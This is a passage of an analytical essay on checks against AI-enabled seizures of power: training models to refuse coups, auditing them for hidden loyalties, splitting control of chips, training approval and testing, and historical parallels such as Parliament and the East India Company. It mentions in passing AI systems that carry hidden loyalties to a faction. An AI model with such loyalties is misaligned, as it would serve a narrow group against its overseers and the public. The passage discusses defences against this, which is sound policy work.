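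People who share this worry have proposed several checks. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and to let outside experts check the systems for hidden loyalties. They also want armed forces to buy AI from more than one supplier. Cotra's rule that companies must sell any model they use themselves would prevent a private monopoly, but it would be hard to apply to a secret government project. Several governments could instead run a project together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, presented as unfinished work, includes a draft treaty for such a project.

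*All Watched Over*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory that an AI safety researcher wrote after a conversation with OpenAI's Sam Altman, argues that no one, including an AI system, should have "a monopoly on intelligence", and that a centralised start is unlikely to lead to a decentralised future. The second claim is too strong as a rule about states. The English parliament that repealed the retaining laws in 1628 also protested against the king's use of his soldiers, and British governments later came to control their army through Parliament. But MPs could bargain with Charles I because he needed their taxes. A government that earned its own income from AI would need its citizens' consent much less.

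Parliament's treatment of the East India Company suggests a more practical check. From 1784 ministers directed the Company's wars while its directors still chose its officers, so neither held all the power. A government could divide control of AI similarly, with one body owning the chips, another approving training runs, and a third, answerable to the legislature, testing the finished models for hidden loyalties. Sastry and colleagues' rule that several parties must agree before a risky training run begins would fit this arrangement.

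A second frontier developer outside the project would be a stronger check. Desierto and Koyama make a similar argument about castles, which gave barons something to fall back on if the king cheated them. But a government that left such a developer in place would not have finished consolidating, and the race it hoped to end would continue. Divided control would also be slower than a single chain of command, so a government that feared losing to China would be tempted to do without it.
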